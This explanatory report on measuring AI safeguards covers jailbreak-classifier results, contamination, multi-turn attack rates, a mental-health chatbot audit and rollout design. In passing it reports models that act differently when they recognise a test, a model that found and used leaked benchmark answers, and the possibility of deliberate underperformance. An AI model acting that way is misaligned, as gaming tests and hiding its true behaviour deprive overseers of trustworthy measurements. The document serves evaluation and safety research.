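The 86% is high partly because the researchers removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so the remaining prompts were likely to work. They also tested the prototype on a sample of prompts that people had written while trying to defeat it. Only about 14% of those succeeded against the safety-trained model without classifiers, and 0.5% succeeded with the classifiers.

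The absolute reductions differed widely, at about 82 and 13.5 percentage points, but the relative reduction was roughly 95% in both tests. The tests used different versions of the model, the classifiers and the grading, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, the match is a reason to publish the relative effect alongside the absolute one, which depends heavily on how the test makers chose the prompts.

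On live traffic, a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 conversations in 5,000. Anthropic's summary of the work describes the rise as not statistically significant. That may be because the paper's error bars treat the two arms as separate samples. A filter can only add refusals to those the model already makes. If both arms used the same stored answers, 19 added refusals and none removed would be far more than chance would produce.

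The false-alarm rate on live traffic also depends on what the classifiers cover. The rise was larger for questions about chemistry. When the researchers also applied the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, false alarms were about 1.74% of live traffic.

For the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic ran the classifiers silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A probe read every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a more expensive classifier. Together they flagged 0.05%. The paper compares four designs:

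| Design | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The improvement in refusals is less clear. In the 2026 paper's own measurements, the final design refused about a third less often than the previous generation, but more often than the other two new designs in the table, which both need more computation. The paper also compares the 0.05% refusal figure in its abstract with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths. But the 0.38% came from a different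 system guarding a different model, on a sample with only about 19 extra refusals.

The 0.05% isn't strictly a false-refusal rate either, because some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. Nobody labelled the month's traffic for harm, so it can't be used to work out how many harmful answers the classifiers would have prevented.

Even real conversations from elsewhere can be a poor guide to a particular service. The researchers set the first two designs in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On Anthropic's own traffic, these designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

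### Items seen in training

Benchmark answers tend to leak online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, had spread to academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test could find them. In some cases, Opus 4.6 identified the test and obtained the answers. A model trained on such pages may also do well on the test because it remembers the items, a problem called contamination.

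Contamination distorts a frozen-model comparison even though both arms use the same model. Suppose that 200 of the 400 harmful requests in the invented example were in the model's training data along with suitable refusals, so the model refuses all 200 in both arms. The 80 requests fulfilled by the model alone and the 20 fulfilled by the full stack then all come from the other 200. On new requests, the safeguards would lower harmful compliance from 40% to 10%, a drop of 30 percentage points rather than the measured 15. Contamination in this example makes the model look safer than it is and the safeguards look less useful than they are.

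If the test items were also in a classifier's training data, the safeguards would look better than they are. Anthropic's researchers guarded against this in both papers. In 2025 they set aside 5,681 attack prompts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. In 2026 they tested the probes only on exchanges with people whose work had never been used in training.

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic's November paper recommends new and varied test data. A tester can write new items after the model's training has ended, match them to the old ones in topic and difficulty, and run both sets with and without the safeguard. If the safeguard's effect clearly differs between the two sets, the new items are the better guide to real use.

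### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because a request looks like a test item. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models behaved worse when they recognised a test, the opposite of what many people expect. The study compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations, drawn from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

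Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The agent's success seems to have depended on what it thought the test was measuring, not on whether it knew it was being tested. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. When they told it what the evaluation was measuring, its success rate rose or fell substantially, depending on whether the description was right. The agent succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. It succeeded in 22.8% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions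 planted in its material, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

In a safeguard comparison, the safeguard can reveal the purpose of the test to the model. Suppose a safety prompt about heeding warnings raises the share of attempts in which the model guesses the right objective from 30% to 60%, and the model guesses the wrong one in the rest. At the success rates above, the score would rise by 0.3 × (61.3 − 22.8), or about 12 percentage points. Much of that gain could disappear in real use, where the model seldom suspects a test and has no objective to guess.

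In Anthropic's safety audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal signals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how much the model's awareness of being tested shaped its behavior. By this measure, awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without this information, readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 is safer or less safe than its scores suggest.

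The true share could also be higher. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which Kumari covers in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. It also considers the possibility of a model deliberately doing badly in a test.

A tester can measure how much artificial-looking items distort a safeguard's apparent effect. The tester edits the features that make the items look artificial, as with cues that give away an item's label, then runs the model with and without the safeguard on both the original and edited items. If the safeguard's effect is about the same on both, those features are probably not distorting it. If the effect is smaller on the edited items, the result from those more realistic items is the one to use.

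### Single questions and long conversations

Attack success rates can change a great deal when a test moves from single questions to conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports results for 15 models from five companies. For more than half of them, the success rate differed by at least 15 percentage points between the two kinds of test. Most of the examples in the report did worse in conversations, such as GPT-5.4, where the rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25%. But three Amazon models did better, so no standard correction can turn a single-question score into a conversation score.

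Part of any such gap comes from the unit of counting. As Kumari describes it, Anthropic fails a simulated conversation if the model gives an inappropriate response at any point. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are harmful, independently of one another, and that a safeguard halves this rate. Over 20 replies, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2% without the safeguard

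1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5% with it

The same safeguard lowers the rate by half a point per reply and by almost 9 points per conversation. Real replies depend on each other, so a tester can't rely on this formula to calculate the rate per conversation and has to run whole conversations. This brings back the problem of simulated users behaving differently from one arm to another.

Long conversations also show why refusal can be the wrong measure. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the November paper on users in crisis, for whom "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

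### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) measured whether at-risk users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, got help. Four of the six researchers work at Slingshot AI, which built Ash. Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model is trained to recognise risk and can direct users to a crisis line. A separate classifier scans the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm.

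The researchers drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An ethics board at New York University exempted the study from full review because the researchers couldn't identify the users. An LLM judge read each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed:

| Conversations | September 2025 | December 2025 |
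|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Of these, missed by the classifier and reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Suicide or self-harm risk confirmed on review | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

In September, a conversation was sent for review if it was flagged in at least one of four readings. That gave the clinicians more work than they could sustain, so in December the researchers required three flags.

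The headline result is 3 failures among the 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. But the clinicians found no risk in 264 of those, and excluding them raises the rate to 0.56%. The model also failed in 3 of the 80 real cases that the classifier had missed, or 3.75%. All three rates are correct, but the last is the most useful for judging how well the model handles cases the classifier misses.

The judge might have missed some cases, so clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. They found risk in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.5% of all conversations. But the sample included only six users at risk, and no failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among such users.

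The audit covers real language that a benchmark writer would be unlikely to invent. One user referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours. The classifier missed it, but the model interpreted it correctly and offered help.

The audit can't show how much the safeguards contributed, because every user had the full system. The researchers tested the conversational model without the classifier, the banner or any system prompt only on benchmarks. On one set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of its answers were potentially harmful, compared with 18.0% to 52.0% for six general-purpose models. The researchers did not test the model alone and the full system on the same items.

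Ignoring the banners in the records would not recover the missing comparison arm, because the classifier also partly shaped the model's later answers. When it detected a risk, it put the model into a more cautious mode for up to five replies. People who share their data may also differ from those who don't, and offering someone a crisis line does not necessarily keep them safe.

### From benchmark to release

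An operator can narrow the gap between a benchmark and real use in three steps before releasing a safeguard to everyone.

To test a safeguard on the mix of requests users actually send, the operator replays real conversations to the frozen model with and without the safeguard. The operator uses only conversations from users who have consented, or removes everything that could identify them. OpenAI uses the same method to compare models. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, based on recorded sessions and a copy of the project files. OpenAI warns that mistakes in these imitations can reveal that the setting is artificial, even when the task is real.

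Harmful requests are rare in stored traffic. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, an operator would need to label about 400,000 requests to find 400 harmful ones. Oversampling suspicious requests and weighting the results to correct for it takes less labelling. If a simple screen marks 10,000 of a million requests as suspicious, and people label 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest, each labelled suspicious request represents 10 requests and each of the others represents 990. The weakness of this method is that a single harmful request found among the unmarked ones would add 990 to an estimated total that should be about 1,000.

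In **silent running**, the safeguard scores live traffic but doesn't act on it, as in Anthropic's test of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Each flag marks an answer that the safeguard would have withheld, so the operator can compare results with and without the safeguard on the same traffic, and users see no new refusals. Silent running also avoids a problem OpenAI describes with ordinary monitoring, where a safeguard that blocks actions hides what the model would have done without it.

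A silent run suits filters better than system prompts, because testing a system prompt this way requires generating a second answer that the user never sees. It can't show how users react to a refusal. Flags after the first in a conversation are also less informative, because a real block would have changed what came next. A model update can shift a classifier's threshold, so the operator should repeat the silent run after each one.

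In a **randomised staged rollout**, the operator switches the safeguard on for a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, and increases the share in stages if nothing goes wrong. This is the only step that measures how people respond, for example whether they reword their requests, complain or leave. The operator should randomise by user rather than by request, since someone who gets a refusal may send the same request again and land in the other group. Before the rollout starts, the operator should write down the limits that would stop it.

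A rollout is much better at measuring refusals than harm. In the invented service, the model alone would give a harmful answer to 0.02% of requests and the full stack to 0.005%. Each arm would need about 87,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if the same users sent many of them. Someone would also have to find the harmful answers among all 174,000 responses.

### Who can go without protection?

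About 17 of the 87,000 requests to the model alone would get a harmful answer, compared with about 4 of the requests to the full stack. This is an uncomfortable way to measure the benefit of the safeguards, because about 13 more people would receive harmful answers.

Medical trials face the same problem, and researchers generally accept random assignment only when they don't know which treatment is better and nobody is denied an established one. The same limit should apply to tests of safeguards. An operator can ethically compare existing safeguards with a new version whose benefits are uncertain, but it should not switch off a protection known to work just to get a cleaner estimate, least of all for people at risk of suicide. Existing safeguards should also stay on during silent running, when the new one monitors without intervening.

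The bare-model arm should therefore be run only in the laboratory, with no real users, and even there it needs care. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed that access. Because users must stay protected, a live trial can measure only what a new safeguard adds to the old ones. The operator has to depend on benchmarks and replays to measure the total effect of the stack.
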